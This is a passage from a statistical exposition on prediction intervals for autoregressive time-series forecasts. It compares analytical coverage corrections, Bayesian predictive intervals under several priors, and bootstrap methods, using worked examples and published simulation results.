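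The result also depends on matching the bias formula to the estimator because, as Kabaila and Syuhada showed, a tiny change in the estimator can change the bias greatly. After a last value of 5 in the worked series, the correction for ordinary least squares lowers both one-step limits by 0.80 before any widening. If the denominator of φ̂ leaves out the first observation instead of the last, the bias is −0.05 and the correction raises both limits by 0.27. A forecaster who took the bias formula from one source and the estimates from a program that uses a different estimator could therefore make the interval worse. Kabaila and Syuhada also prove that the asymptotic efficiency of the corrected interval does not depend on this bias, so in long series neither estimator has an advantage in efficiency.

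### Algebra and simulation

The expansion above involved one unknown parameter. An AR(p) with an unknown mean and innovation variance has p + 2 parameters, and the expansion requires the bias of every estimate, all their variances and covariances, and the matching derivatives of the coverage at each horizon. That means three biases and six variances and covariances for an AR(1), and six biases and 21 variances and covariances for an AR(4). Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox took about a page to derive the one-step correction for an AR(1) in which only the coefficient was unknown. They listed the AR(1) with all parameters unknown among the problems that still needed a tractable method.

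Their general formula also requires the forecaster to identify an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data that by itself carries no information about the parameters but shows how precisely the sample determines them. In an AR(1), the spread of the lagged values relative to its expected size is roughly such a statistic. Vidoni (2004), in *Improved prediction intervals for stochastic process models*, derived a corrected limit that doesn't require specifying an ancillary statistic and matches the target coverage to the same order, both given the conditioning information and on average. In 2009, Vidoni published a relatively simple predictive distribution function whose quantiles are the corrected limits. It applies to autoregressions and to ARCH models, in which the size of the innovations depends on past values. Helske and Nyblom nonetheless consider the expressions fairly complicated even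 in rather simple models.

A forecaster can easily estimate the coverage error by simulating series with fixed last values, as described earlier, and averaging the coverage of the plug-in limits they give. Kabaila and Syuhada (2008), in *Improved Prediction Limits For AR(p) and ARCH(p) Processes*, use simulation to construct a limit that requires almost no algebra and has the same asymptotic coverage as the limits of Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox and of Vidoni. Their method can improve a plug-in limit at any horizon, and they illustrate it with one-step forecasts from a zero-mean AR(2) model and an ARCH(2) model.

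Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni, in *A note on simultaneous calibrated prediction intervals for time series*, change the nominal level instead. They find the actual coverage of the plug-in limit as a function of its nominal level, then invert this function to get the nominal level whose actual coverage equals the target. The function depends on the true parameters, so they estimate it by simulating from the fitted model. Their AR(1) simulations use 20 observations, a known mean of zero and a last value of 1. The table shows the percentage coverage of upper limits for the next value, including limits from the order-1/n formula extended to an unknown σ estimated by maximum likelihood.

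| φ | Nominal level | Plug-in, formula | Plug-in, simulated | Calibrated, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 94.8 |

The formula agrees with the simulated plug-in coverage to within half a percentage point, even with so few observations. In the second row, the bias of φ̂ accounts for more than half of the shortfall in coverage. Calibration restores nearly all the lost coverage in three of the four cases and almost none in the other. With only 1,000 simulated series per case, differences of one point may be noise, but a shortfall of 3.6 points is too large to dismiss.

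Fonseca and colleagues' results seem to depend noticeably on the last value when the series is persistent, although they conclude that it matters little. With φ = 0.8 and a nominal level of 90%, they computed the probability that the next two values both stay below their plug-in limits. It was 89.0% after a last value of −1, 86.8% after 0 and 84.8% after 1. The probability falls because estimates of φ tend to be too low, which pulls the forecast towards zero. This raises the upper limit when the series ends below its mean and lowers it when the series ends above. Calibration brought the three figures to 90.0%, 89.8% and 89.1%. With five future values and a last value of 1, it raised the joint coverage only from 80.9% to 86.1%. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that this is because they adjust a single multiplier for all five limits.

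### Hansen's adjustment without normality

These formulas all assume that the innovations have a distribution of known shape, usually the normal. If the innovations are shifted exponentials with σ = 1, 90% of them lie between −0.95 and 2.00, so a symmetric interval of ±1.645 is wrong even if the coefficients are known exactly. A forecaster can instead use quantiles of the residuals, adding the 95% quantile to the forecast to get the upper limit. Each limit is then the sum of two estimates, the forecast and a residual quantile, and ignoring their sampling error again makes the interval unreliable in short series.

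Hansen (2006), in *Interval Forecasts and Parameter Uncertainty*, proposes multiplying the endpoints by a factor that depends on the asymptotic variance of their estimates. The normal case suggests why a proportional adjustment is reasonable. With σ = 1, an upper limit whose estimate has variance V needs to move up by ½zV to offset the coverage lost to estimation error, which multiplies its distance z from the forecast by 1 + V/2. The method assumes only that the errors are independent of the variables used to forecast, not that they are normal. This rules out series whose shocks are larger at some levels than at others. Hansen illustrates the method with a simulation experiment and the monthly US unemployment rate.

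Dropping normality makes the estimate of the limit less precise. With 30 residuals, the 95% quantile lies between the largest and the second largest. If the innovations are normal, the quantile's standard error is about 0.39σ, compared with 0.21σ for 1.645s. With 100 residuals, the figures are 0.21σ and 0.12σ. In a 2012 lecture, Hansen describes residual quantiles as reasonably accurate from about 100 observations and recommends the normal approximation for very small samples. But parameter uncertainty matters most below 100 observations, so the series that most need Hansen's correction are often too short to provide good residual quantiles.

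In longer series, the choice between residual and normal quantiles may make little difference. In a lecture example, Hansen uses 207 observations to produce a GDP forecast of 1.31, first scaling the residuals by a standard deviation that changes over time. The 10% and 90% quantiles of the scaled residuals are −1.18 and 1.26, close to the normal ±1.28, and the 80% interval runs from −1.07 to 3.8. Normal quantiles would lower the bottom of the interval by about 0.2 and hardly change the top.

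### When the model is wrong or not stationary

The coverage expansions assume that the fitted model is correct. De Luna tried to relax this in 2000 with a widened interval for an AR(1) fitted to a series of some other kind. He replaced the usual variance of φ̂, (1 − φ²)/n, with w/n, where w is the sum over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on of

(ρₖ₊₁ + ρₖ₋₁ − 2ρ₁ρₖ)²

and ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart. If the series really is an AR(1), w equals 1 − φ² and nothing changes.

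Syuhada found a gap in de Luna's argument. The expansion assumes that, once the last value is known, φ̂ contains no further information about the next value. This can fail when the model omits a lag, as in the earlier example. A correct expansion then has to account for the remaining dependence between φ̂ and the next value, as well as for the variance of φ̂.

The formulas also lose their justification as φ approaches 1, because their expressions for the variance and bias of φ̂ come from the theory of stationary series. At φ = 1, the variance formula gives zero, although φ̂ still varies from sample to sample. The regression interval is less affected because it uses the observed sum of squares instead of the theoretical variance, but its t multiple still relies on φ̂ being roughly normal, which is not the case near a unit root.

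## Bayesian predictive intervals

The correction formulas treat the coefficient as fixed and its estimate as varying from sample to sample. A Bayesian instead treats the data, and therefore the estimate, as fixed and gives the unknown coefficient a probability distribution. The forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which describes the parameters before the data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability density of the observed series at each possible parameter value. Rescaling the product so that it integrates to one gives the posterior distribution.

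### Averaging over the parameters

With known parameters and normal innovations, the future value has a normal distribution around its forecast. The Bayesian takes this normal distribution for every possible φ and σ and averages them, weighting each by its posterior density:

p(yₙ₊ₕ given the data) = ∫∫ p(yₙ₊ₕ given φ, σ and the data) · p(φ, σ given the data) dφ dσ

The average is the predictive distribution. A 90% interval runs from its 5% quantile to its 95% quantile.

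Suppose that, in the worked series, σ is 1 and φ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. The four-step forecasts are then 0.48 and 1.31, with innovation variances of 1.85 and 3.00. The predictive variance is the sum of an innovation part, which is the average innovation variance (2.42), and an estimation part, which is the variance of the two forecasts around their average (0.17). The total is 2.60, compared with 2.31 from the plug-in formula. The innovation part alone exceeds the plug-in figure because raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the innovation variance by more than lowering it to 0.7 reduces it.

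The Bayesian approach avoids Kabaila's puzzle about which repetitions to imagine, but its 90% coverage is an average over the prior. If we repeatedly drew parameters from the prior and generated a series from each draw, the intervals would contain the future value 90% of the time. For any one fixed φ, the coverage can be higher or lower.

### One step ahead

The usual starting point is a flat prior, which is uniform over all values of the coefficients and of log σ. In terms of σ itself, its density is proportional to 1/σ. It is not a true probability distribution, because its total is infinite, but the posterior is a proper one if the regression has more observations than coefficients. Let β be the vector of the intercept and the p lag coefficients, and let n count the rows of the regression. The posterior then has two pieces:

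(n − p − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom

β given σ has a normal distribution with mean β̂ and covariance matrix σ²(X′X)⁻¹

The next value is x′β plus a new innovation. Given σ, the two terms are independent and normal, so their sum is normal with mean x′β̂ and variance σ²(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x). Averaging over σ gives a Student t distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom. Helske and Nyblom point out that this interval is identical to the regression-type interval. For the worked series it is 1.60 ± 1.74.

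That interval is only approximate for a frequentist in an autoregression, but it is exact for a Bayesian. Once the data are fixed, the lagged values are known numbers, and the likelihood has the same normal shape in β as it would if an experimenter had chosen them. The only simplification is that this likelihood conditions on the first p observations.

The posterior for φ in the worked series is therefore symmetric around 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, even though the least squares estimator is biased and its sampling distribution is skewed. Sims and Uhlig (1991), in *Understanding Unit Rooters*, used three-dimensional graphs to show how a symmetric posterior is compatible with a skewed sampling distribution, and that the difference persists in long series if there may be a unit root. A flat prior does not correct the bias of φ̂, so the interval stays centred on 1.60, whereas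 the coverage correction moved its centre up by 0.083.

### Several steps ahead

Beyond one step, the predictive distribution has no standard form. Each future value has a t distribution given the values before it, so the joint density of the next h values is a product of h t densities. Liu (1994) takes this result from Broemeling and Land in *Multiperiod Bayesian Forecasts for AR Models*. Finding the density of the last value alone requires integrating the joint density over the first h − 1 values.

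Helske and Nyblom integrate over the parameters instead. Given the parameters, the h-step forecast distribution is normal with a known mean and variance, so only the parameters need simulating:

1. Draw a number q from the chi-squared distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom, and set σᵢ² = (n − p − 1)s²/q.
2. Draw coefficients βᵢ from the normal distribution with mean β̂ and covariance matrix σᵢ²(X′X)⁻¹.
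3. Run the equation forward with βᵢ to get the forecast mᵢ, and compute the ψ weights to get vᵢ = √(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²ₕ₋₁).
4. Repeat these steps N times. For any candidate limit b, the probability that the future value falls below b is approximately the average of Φ((b − mᵢ)/(σᵢvᵢ)) over the N draws.
5. Find the b at which this average equals 5%, and the b at which it equals 95%.

The first two steps draw from the exact posterior. In the fourth step, Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so each draw contributes the probability we would calculate if its parameters were known to be correct. The average of these probabilities always increases with b, so the last step is a simple search.

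For the worked series, the Bayesian interval at four steps is −1.74 to 3.81. The plug-in interval is −1.68 to 3.32, and the widened interval with a t multiple is −1.87 to 3.51. Nearly all of the Bayesian adjustment to the plug-in interval is at the upper limit, as it was when the limits moved separately to correct their coverage. The posterior for φ is symmetric but affects the forecast asymmetrically. A coefficient one standard deviation above the estimate gives a forecast of 1.37 with a standard deviation of 1.75, while a coefficient one standard deviation below gives a forecast of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 1.35. High coefficients therefore add a long upper tail, while low ones change the lower tail very little.

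Helske and Nyblom estimate the simulation error in each limit by dividing the standard error of the average in step 4 by the slope of that average at the limit. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a forecaster can make it as small as necessary by increasing N.

### Simulating the future values themselves

Thompson and Miller had proposed a different simulation in 1986, called "sampling the future". As Liu describes it, their method also begins by drawing the innovation variance and then the coefficients from the posterior. It then draws h innovations and runs the equation forward to produce one artificial future. After 10,000 such paths, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the simulated values at step h are the limits of the prediction interval.

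Both methods converge to the same interval, but sampling future paths is noisier. Each path contributes only whether its value fell below the limit, while each draw in Helske and Nyblom's method contributes the probability of falling below it. For the worked series at four steps ahead, matching the precision of their method would take about 11 times as many paths as draws for the upper limit and about 80 times as many for the lower limit.

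With whole paths, a forecaster can estimate the probability of events that involve several dates, such as negative growth in at least one of the next four years. As Helske notes, drawing each date's value from its own predictive distribution would lose the dependence between the values.

Liu derived an approximation that needs no simulation. It replaces the lag coefficients with their posterior means and keeps the uncertainty about the intercept and σ, which gives a t distribution at every horizon. He proved that its variance is never too large at one step, though it is often slightly too small. In tests on simulated series and on US unemployment and output, its results at short horizons were close to those from sampling future values. It failed most clearly on a simulated series with a unit root and 50 observations, where the predictive distribution was skewed to the right and so could not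 be matched by a symmetric t distribution.

For models beyond autoregressions, the posterior is not a simple combination of chi-squared and normal distributions. Snyder and colleagues use an approximate posterior for exponential smoothing models, a family related to ARIMA, and simulate future values. Helske also draws from a normal approximation, but corrects for the approximation error by weighting each draw by the ratio of its true posterior density to its approximate density.

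### Flat, Jeffreys and reference priors

Such weights also let the forecaster use other priors for an autoregression. The forecaster keeps the draws from the flat-prior posterior, multiplies each term in the average by the new prior density at that draw, and divides by the sum of the weights. Helske and Nyblom compared four priors this way, listed below for the coefficient of an AR(1).

| Prior | Density of φ | Range |
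|---|---|---|
| Flat | constant | all values |
| Flat, stationary | ½ | −1 to 1 |
| Jeffreys | 1/(π√(1 − φ²)) | −1 to 1 |
| Reference | half the Jeffreys density | −1 to 1 |
| | 1/(2πφ√(φ² − 1)), mirrored for negative φ | beyond −1 and 1 |

The flat prior allows explosive series. In the worked series, the posterior probability that φ exceeds 1 is only about 4%, but those values account for more than a fifth of the probability above the four-step upper limit. Excluding them would lower that limit from 3.81 to about 3.6. Uhlig (1994), in *What Macroeconomists Should Know about Unit Roots*, likewise warns that the tails of the predictive density can be sensitive to how the prior treats explosive values.

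Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data can determine the parameters. In a stationary AR(1), the standard error of φ̂ is proportional to √(1 − φ²), so the prior density is proportional to 1/√(1 − φ²). This prior puts 29% of its probability on coefficients beyond 0.9 in absolute value, compared with 10% for the flat stationary prior. When φ̂ is positive, this pulls the posterior towards higher persistence, which offsets some of the bias of least squares.

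Phillips (1990), in *To Criticize the Critics*, argued that a flat prior on an autoregressive coefficient biases the results towards stationarity because it ignores what is known in advance about how the coefficient affects the behaviour of the series. Phillips re-examined 14 US economic series for stochastic trends, which never return to a fixed path, and found evidence of them in seven series under Jeffreys-type priors but in only three under flat priors.

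Phillips's version of the Jeffreys prior also covers explosive series, but gives them very large weight. Its formula, listed in Yang and Berger's *A Catalog of Noninformative Priors*, depends on the sample size. With 30 observations and a series that starts at zero, it gives φ = 1.2 about 60 times the weight of φ = 0.8. Berger and Yang (1994), in *Noninformative Priors and Bayesian Testing for the AR(1) Model*, found that their own approach, the reference prior, also had difficulties with explosive values. They recommended the symmetrised version in the table, which treats φ and 1/φ alike and puts half its probability on stationary values and half on explosive ones. Helske and Nyblom know of no extension to more lags.

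In their simulations with 30 observations, the choice of prior made little difference for an AR(1) unless φ was near 1, where the reference prior came closest to nominal coverage. For AR(2) series with slowly decaying autocorrelation, every prior they tried gave coverage below 90%, though still much better than the plug-in interval's. Jeffreys's prior did slightly better than the flat priors for these series.

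### Choosing a prior for its coverage

Helske and Nyblom use these priors simply as weighting schemes for the predictive distribution, and don't claim that any of them describes real beliefs about φ. They call a prior objective if its intervals have about the same frequentist and Bayesian coverage.

*The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 2004) defends this kind of practice with an example from medical testing. A psychiatrist wanted a frequentist 95% interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease, based on three estimated rates. With samples of 20, intervals from Jeffreys priors missed the true value about 2.5% of the time on each side. In one case, a standard formula missed 0.04% of the time on one side and 4.4% on the other. Berger is more cautious about flat priors adopted out of habit, which need to be checked another way.

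Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, treats coverage as a minimum requirement. He imagines a physicist who has paid a statistician for thousands of carefully reasoned Bayesian 95% intervals and learns years later that only 3% of them contained the true value. The statistician replies that he had guaranteed coherence, not coverage. Wasserman accepts that an interval can have correct coverage and still be absurd, but concludes that one should then require other properties in addition to coverage.

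Many Bayesians object that a prior chosen in this way depends on the model and the sampling scheme, so it is no longer a statement about the parameters. Two experiments with proportional likelihoods can then lead to different conclusions, which violates the likelihood principle. Berger concedes this but considers the violations minor in practice. Kadane (2006), in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, asks what analysis supports that judgement. He also argues that the label "objective" lets analysts avoid justifying their assumptions, whereas those who admit that a prior is personal have to persuade readers that it is reasonable. Draper, in *Coherence and calibration*, takes a middle position, arguing that all Bayesian work is subjective but should also aim for good calibration, which diffuse priors only sometimes provide.

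Stock (1991), in *Bayesian Approaches to the 'Unit Root' Problem*, raises a frequentist objection, asking why anyone should treat the coefficient as random and construct a prior if the aim is to reproduce classical results. In his simulations with a unit root, 100 observations and a fitted constant and trend, 95% intervals for the coefficient under a flat prior contained the true value only 39% of the time. Phillips's alternative prior does not suit every series either. Stock cites work by Kim and Maddala in which it gave estimates substantially biased towards 1 when the true coefficient was 0.5, while the flat prior showed little bias.

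Stock's objection is weaker for forecasts than for coefficients. He could cite classical intervals for the coefficient that work near a unit root, but there is no exact classical interval for a forecast several steps ahead, and the approximate formulas need pages of algebra. The forecast interval is also less sensitive to the prior, because most of its width comes from future innovations. A prior that makes the interval for φ seriously misleading may change the forecast interval's coverage by only a percentage point or two, at least when φ is well below 1.

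### British and Spanish growth

Helske and Nyblom applied their method to annual GDP growth in the United Kingdom and Spain. They fitted an AR(1) to each series for 1962 to 2001, then used 100,000 draws to compute nominal 90% prediction intervals for 2002 to 2011. The estimated coefficient was 0.35 for the UK and 0.65 for Spain, and the innovations had standard deviations of 1.93 and 1.83 percentage points, respectively.

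| Series and horizon | Plug-in | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1 year | −0.32 to 6.04 | −0.45 to 6.16 | −0.46 to 6.09 |
| UK, 10 years | −0.69 to 6.09 | −0.96 to 6.39 | −1.00 to 6.27 |
| Spain, 1 year | 0.62 to 6.65 | 0.50 to 6.77 | 0.55 to 7.16 |
| Spain, 10 years | −0.40 to 7.52 | −1.07 to 8.01 | −1.10 to 9.83 |

Ten years ahead, the flat prior widens the British interval by 8% and the Spanish one by 15%. For Spain, the order-1/n variance of the estimated mean and the t multiple account for a little over half of the increase. Most of the rest comes from posterior draws with a higher autoregressive coefficient, which imply a more variable series and a less certain mean.

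In Helske and Nyblom's simulations from the fitted models, the plug-in interval's ten-year coverage for Spain was 0.850. The flat prior raised it to 0.892, and Jeffreys's prior raised it to 0.895. For the UK, coverage rose from 0.881 to 0.906 with the flat prior and to 0.907 with Jeffreys's prior.

The two priors have almost the same coverage for Spain, yet their upper limits are 8.01 and 9.83. Simulation error is only about 0.02 for the higher limit, too small to explain the gap. Coverage is an average over many simulated series, but Spain's actual series began unusually far from its long-run mean. With Jeffreys's prior, Helske and Nyblom also included the probability of the first observation under a stationary model. A distant starting value is more plausible if the series is very persistent, so draws with a high coefficient received large weights. Helske and Nyblom concluded that the flat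 prior, with the first observation taken as given, was preferable here.

In 2009, growth in both countries fell below all three intervals. A 90% interval should miss one year in ten on average, but it would have taken a level of 99.2% to include the Spanish value and 99.84% to include the British one. Allowing for estimation error lowered the ten-year limits by only 0.3 points for the UK and 0.7 for Spain, too little to include the 2009 values.

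Judging by the data alone, Helske and Nyblom regarded the falls as single, very unlikely events, because growth in 2010 and 2011 was back within the intervals. But given what they knew of the euro crisis by the end of 2012, they thought forecasters should seriously consider a structural break. They still suggested their method as a default for autoregressions, because it takes little computing and hardly ever does worse than the plug-in interval. To check the prior for a particular series, they recommended simulating from the fitted model, as they had done for Spain and the UK.

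## Bootstrap intervals

Unlike the Bayesian simulation, which assumes normal innovations, a bootstrap needs no prior and no particular innovation distribution. The forecaster simulates artificial series from the fitted model, re-estimates the coefficients on each, and draws innovations from the residuals. This also avoids the bias formulas and derivatives of the analytical corrections. However, a short series provides few residuals to draw from, and the coverage of bootstrap intervals is usually still below the nominal level.

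### The forward bootstrap

The method of Pascual and colleagues has five steps:

1. Fit the AR(p) and compute the residuals. Subtract their mean and multiply them by √((n − p)/(n − 2p)).
2. From p starting values, run the fitted equation forward to produce an artificial series of n values, drawing each innovation at random from the residuals, with replacement. Re-estimate the coefficients on this series.
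3. Go back to the real series. From its last p observed values, run the equation forward h steps with the new coefficients, adding a newly drawn residual at each step. Record the value at step h.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. For a 90% interval, take the 5% and 95% quantiles of the recorded values.

The residuals drawn in step 3 account for the innovation part of the forecast error, and the re-estimated coefficients from step 2 for the estimation part. The factor in step 1, which Pascual and colleagues take from Stine, corrects for the fact that least squares residuals are smaller on average than the true innovations. It is only 1.018 for an AR(1) with 30 observations, but 1.047 for an AR(2) with 25.

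In the worked series, the estimated coefficient is 0.8 and the last value is 2. Suppose one artificial series gives a new coefficient of 0.72, and the residuals drawn for the next two dates are 0.5 and −1.1. The simulated next value is 0.72 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.94, and the one after is 0.72 × 1.94 − 1.1 = 0.30. Another repetition might give a coefficient of 0.83 and two different residuals. The recorded values therefore reflect both sources of error in the real forecast, which are the estimated coefficient and the unknown future shocks.

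In 1997, Cao and colleagues proposed a faster method that skips step 2 and uses the original coefficients in every repetition, so the interval reflects only the innovation part of the forecast error. In the worked series, every simulated next value would be 1.60 plus a residual, and if the residuals looked normal, the result would be the plug-in interval again. The method still corrects the interval's shape when the innovations are skewed, and it works nearly as well as the full bootstrap in a long series, where the estimation part is negligible. In a short series, it has the same defect as the textbook formula.

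Saving computing time mattered more in 1997 than it does now. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero report in *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression* that, with 1,000 repetitions on a series of 50 observations, the method of Cao and colleagues took 0.04 seconds and the full forward bootstrap took 0.9 seconds.

### Simulating backwards

Thombs and Schucany's method of 1990 also re-estimates the coefficients, but its artificial series all end in the observed last p values. As in Syuhada's simulations with fixed last values, the series run backwards in time, but without assuming normal innovations. For an AR(1) with mean zero, the backward equation is

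yₜ = φyₜ₊₁ + eₜ

Each eₜ is a random draw from the residuals of this equation. The forecast then runs forward from the real last value, as in step 3 above. The re-estimated coefficients therefore vary as they would among series that end where the real one does, rather than among all series as in the forward bootstrap. Kabaila's objection to fixing the last values applies to the backward method in particular.

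The backward method also draws the backward errors eₜ at random, which destroys any dependence among them. These errors are uncorrelated with one another, but they are generally not independent unless the innovations are normal. McCullough (1994), in *Bootstrapping forecast intervals*, calls such residuals inappropriate for resampling and uses a newer method that produces independent ones. Breidt, Davis and Dunsmuir published an improved backward bootstrap in 1995.

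Many models have no usable backward equation. Pascual and colleagues give the example of GARCH models, in which the variance of each shock depends on earlier shocks. Models with moving-average terms are also difficult, because in principle the whole sample would have to stay fixed. The forward bootstrap handles both kinds of model, and this flexibility is a stronger argument for it than any difference in coverage for plain autoregressions.

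### Simulated values and simulated errors

Pascual and colleagues use the percentile method, which takes quantiles of simulated future values. Masarotto (1990) instead simulates forecast errors and adds their quantiles to the original forecast. Pan and Politis (2016) do the same in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear and nonparametric autoregressions*, where they call the forecast error the "predictive root".

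To simulate an error, the forecaster treats the fitted model as the truth and the re-estimated model as an estimate of it. The forecaster computes the future value from the original coefficients and newly drawn residuals, and the forecast from the re-estimated coefficients. Both calculations start from the last p observed values. In the example above, the future value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.10 and the forecast is 0.72 × 2 = 1.44, so the error is 0.66. Adding this error to the original forecast of 1.60 gives 2.26, whereas the percentile method gave 1.94.

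A low re-estimate of the coefficient lowers the simulated value in the percentile method, but in the error method it lowers the simulated forecast and so raises the error. These effects do not average out across the artificial series, because least squares underestimates persistence in them, just as it does in the original series. For the worked series, the re-estimates should average about 0.75, by the bias formula −2φ/n. The table below shows the effect on the 90% interval for the next value, assuming that the residuals have the quantiles of a normal distribution with σ = 1.

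| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.04 to 3.24 |
| Quantiles of simulated values | −0.19 to 3.18 |
| Quantiles of simulated errors | 0.02 to 3.39 |
| Limits moved separately by formula | 0.00 to 3.37 |

Both bootstrap intervals are wider than the plug-in interval by the same amount, but their centres are 0.21 apart. The percentile method repeats the bias of least squares and moves the interval towards the mean, away from where the next value is likely to be. The error method moves the interval the other way and almost matches the analytical correction. The two differ slightly because the analytical formula uses the bias given a last value of 2, whereas the forward bootstrap reproduces the average bias over all last values.

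At longer horizons, the percentile method has the advantage that its ψ weights vary between repetitions, because it generates each future value with a different set of coefficients. The error method uses the original coefficients for all simulated future values, so its innovation part has the same variance as in the plug-in formula. Neither method is clearly better at every horizon.

Pascual and colleagues object that intervals built from forecast errors are centred on a linear forecast, which could be inappropriate when innovations are skewed. This matters little for the version described here because it adds a separate quantile to the forecast for each limit, so the upper limit can be much further from the forecast than the lower one.

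### Pertinent intervals

Proofs that a bootstrap works usually show that its coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. Such a proof is weak evidence that the interval accounts for estimation error, because that error disappears in the limit. The coverage of Cao and colleagues' method also approaches the nominal level, as does that of the plug-in interval if the innovations are normal. *Predictive inference for locally stationary time series* (2017) concludes that the performance of these intervals must be judged by finite-sample simulations.

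Pan and Politis also use a stricter theoretical standard, which they call pertinence. For a one-step forecast from an AR(1) with mean zero, the real and simulated errors are

(φ − φ̂)yₙ + εₙ₊₁ and (φ̂ − φ̂*)yₙ + ε*ₙ₊₁

where φ̂* is the re-estimated coefficient and ε*ₙ₊₁ is a drawn residual. An interval is pertinent if the simulated innovation has nearly the same distribution as the real one, the simulated estimation part has nearly the same distribution as the real one after both are multiplied by √n, and the two simulated parts are independent. Multiplying by √n stops the estimation part from vanishing as the sample grows, so a method that omits it fails the test however long the series.

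Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, compare pertinent intervals with quantile intervals, which take quantiles of future values simulated without re-estimating the model. They expect quantile intervals to contain the future value too rarely in short series. That criticism does not apply to Pascual and colleagues' interval, which also uses quantiles of future values but re-estimates the coefficients.

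A pertinent interval is guaranteed to include a good approximation to the parameter estimation error only when n is large, and 25 observations may not be enough.

### Predictive residuals

Pan and Politis also use predictive residuals instead of ordinary ones. An ordinary residual tends to be too small because the model is fitted to all the observations, including the one for which the residual is calculated. To calculate a predictive residual, the forecaster drops one observation from the regression, refits the model and records the new fit's error on the dropped observation. The forecaster repeats this for every date.

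Least squares gives the predictive residuals without refitting. Each one equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − ℓₜ, where ℓₜ is the leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an observation affects its own fitted value. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. An AR(2) with an intercept fitted to 25 observations has 23 residuals and three coefficients, so the average leverage is 0.13. The standard deviation of the ordinary residuals is then about 7% below σ, and that of the predictive residuals is about 7% above it.

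Predictive residuals are too large to be estimates of the innovations because each is close to an actual one-step forecast error, which already includes some estimation error. The bootstrap then adds estimation error a second time. This double counting is useful in short series because it offsets other shortfalls. It becomes negligible as the sample grows, and *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) and Wu and Politis both treat the two kinds of residuals as equivalent in long series.

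### The simulations of Pascual, Romo and Ruiz

Pascual and colleagues tested their method in the AR(2) simulations described earlier, with coefficients 1.75 and −0.76, and computed each bootstrap interval from 1,000 repetitions. The table shows the results for normal innovations and n = 25, with lengths averaged over the 95% intervals.

| Horizon | Method | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 80% | Length at 95% |
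|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard (plug-in) | 92.2 | 76.0 | 3.88 |
| 1 | Thombs and Schucany | 90.7 | 75.6 | 3.84 |
| 1 | Pascual, Romo and Ruiz | 92.1 | 77.8 | 4.16 |
| 3 | Standard (plug-in) | 87.4 | 70.0 | 11.19 |
| 3 | Thombs and Schucany | 87.5 | 70.1 | 11.12 |
| 3 | Pascual, Romo and Ruiz | 89.3 | 73.3 | 12.57 |

Most of the 95% figures for normal innovations appear only in the 1999 working paper, where "ST" in the tables means the standard interval, not Stine's. Pascual and colleagues repeat some of these results in the version published in 2004 and label the same figures "BJ", for Box and Jenkins.

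Three steps ahead, the forward bootstrap makes up about a quarter of the standard interval's coverage shortfall at the 95% level and about a third at the 80% level. One step ahead, it has no advantage at the 95% level but increases coverage by almost two percentage points at the 80% level. The standard errors of these averages are between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the three-step gains are real, but they are small compared with the remaining shortfall and shrink quickly as the series gets longer. At n = 100, both intervals cover 93.7% at three steps, and the standard interval is slightly ahead at one step, with 94.5% against 94.1%.

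Thombs and Schucany's intervals do no better than the standard ones here. The version by Breidt, Davis and Dunsmuir comes closer to the forward bootstrap, covering 89.2% at three steps. A bootstrap by Kabaila covers only 83.0%, even though its intervals are a third longer than the forward bootstrap's. Pascual and colleagues suggest that their method may do better because re-estimated coefficients vary less when the last observations are not fixed. That is hard to reconcile with the table, since less variation should shorten the intervals, and theirs are longer.

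Bootstraps have a clearer advantage when the innovations are not normal. In the contaminated case, nine tenths of the innovations have mean −1, one tenth have mean 9, and both groups have variance 1. If the parameters are known, the correct 95% one-step interval runs from about 2.9 below the forecast to 9.7 above it. The standard interval is almost the same length but extends 6.2 on both sides, so it is too low. With n = 100, future values fell above the standard interval 9.8% of the time and below it only 0.01%. For the forward bootstrap, these figures were 3.4% and 2.8%. Its coverage was 93.8%, compared with 90.2% for the standard interval.

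The bootstrap also balances the tails better when the innovations are exponential. In that case, the standard 80% one-step interval covers too much because future values rarely fall below it. With n = 100, 10.8% of future values fell below the forward bootstrap interval and 10.4% fell above it. A forecaster who needs a reliable lower limit would prefer the bootstrap despite its lower total coverage.

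One result that looks bad for the standard interval is probably an error. Pascual and colleagues also simulated a series that follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 after being differenced twice to make it stationary. At three steps, the ψ weights are 1, 2.5 and 4.25, and a 95% interval with known parameters is 19.72 long. The standard interval's reported average length is 27.10 for n = 25, 27.47 for n = 50 and 27.66 for n = 100. The plug-in formula should approach 19.72 as the estimates improve, but the reported lengths move away from it. The one-step lengths are correct, so a mistake in computing the later weights seems more likely than a failure of the formula.

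### Why bootstrap intervals still cover too little

Part of the problem is the small number of residuals. If the coefficients are known and 23 past innovations are available, the bootstrap draws each with probability 1/23, or 4.3%. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves in each tail, so the smallest and largest of the 23 set the limits. A new innovation is equally likely to take any of the 24 ranks in the combined sample, so it falls between those limits with probability 22/24, or 91.7%, whatever the distribution. Coverage is therefore more than three points too low even without estimation error.

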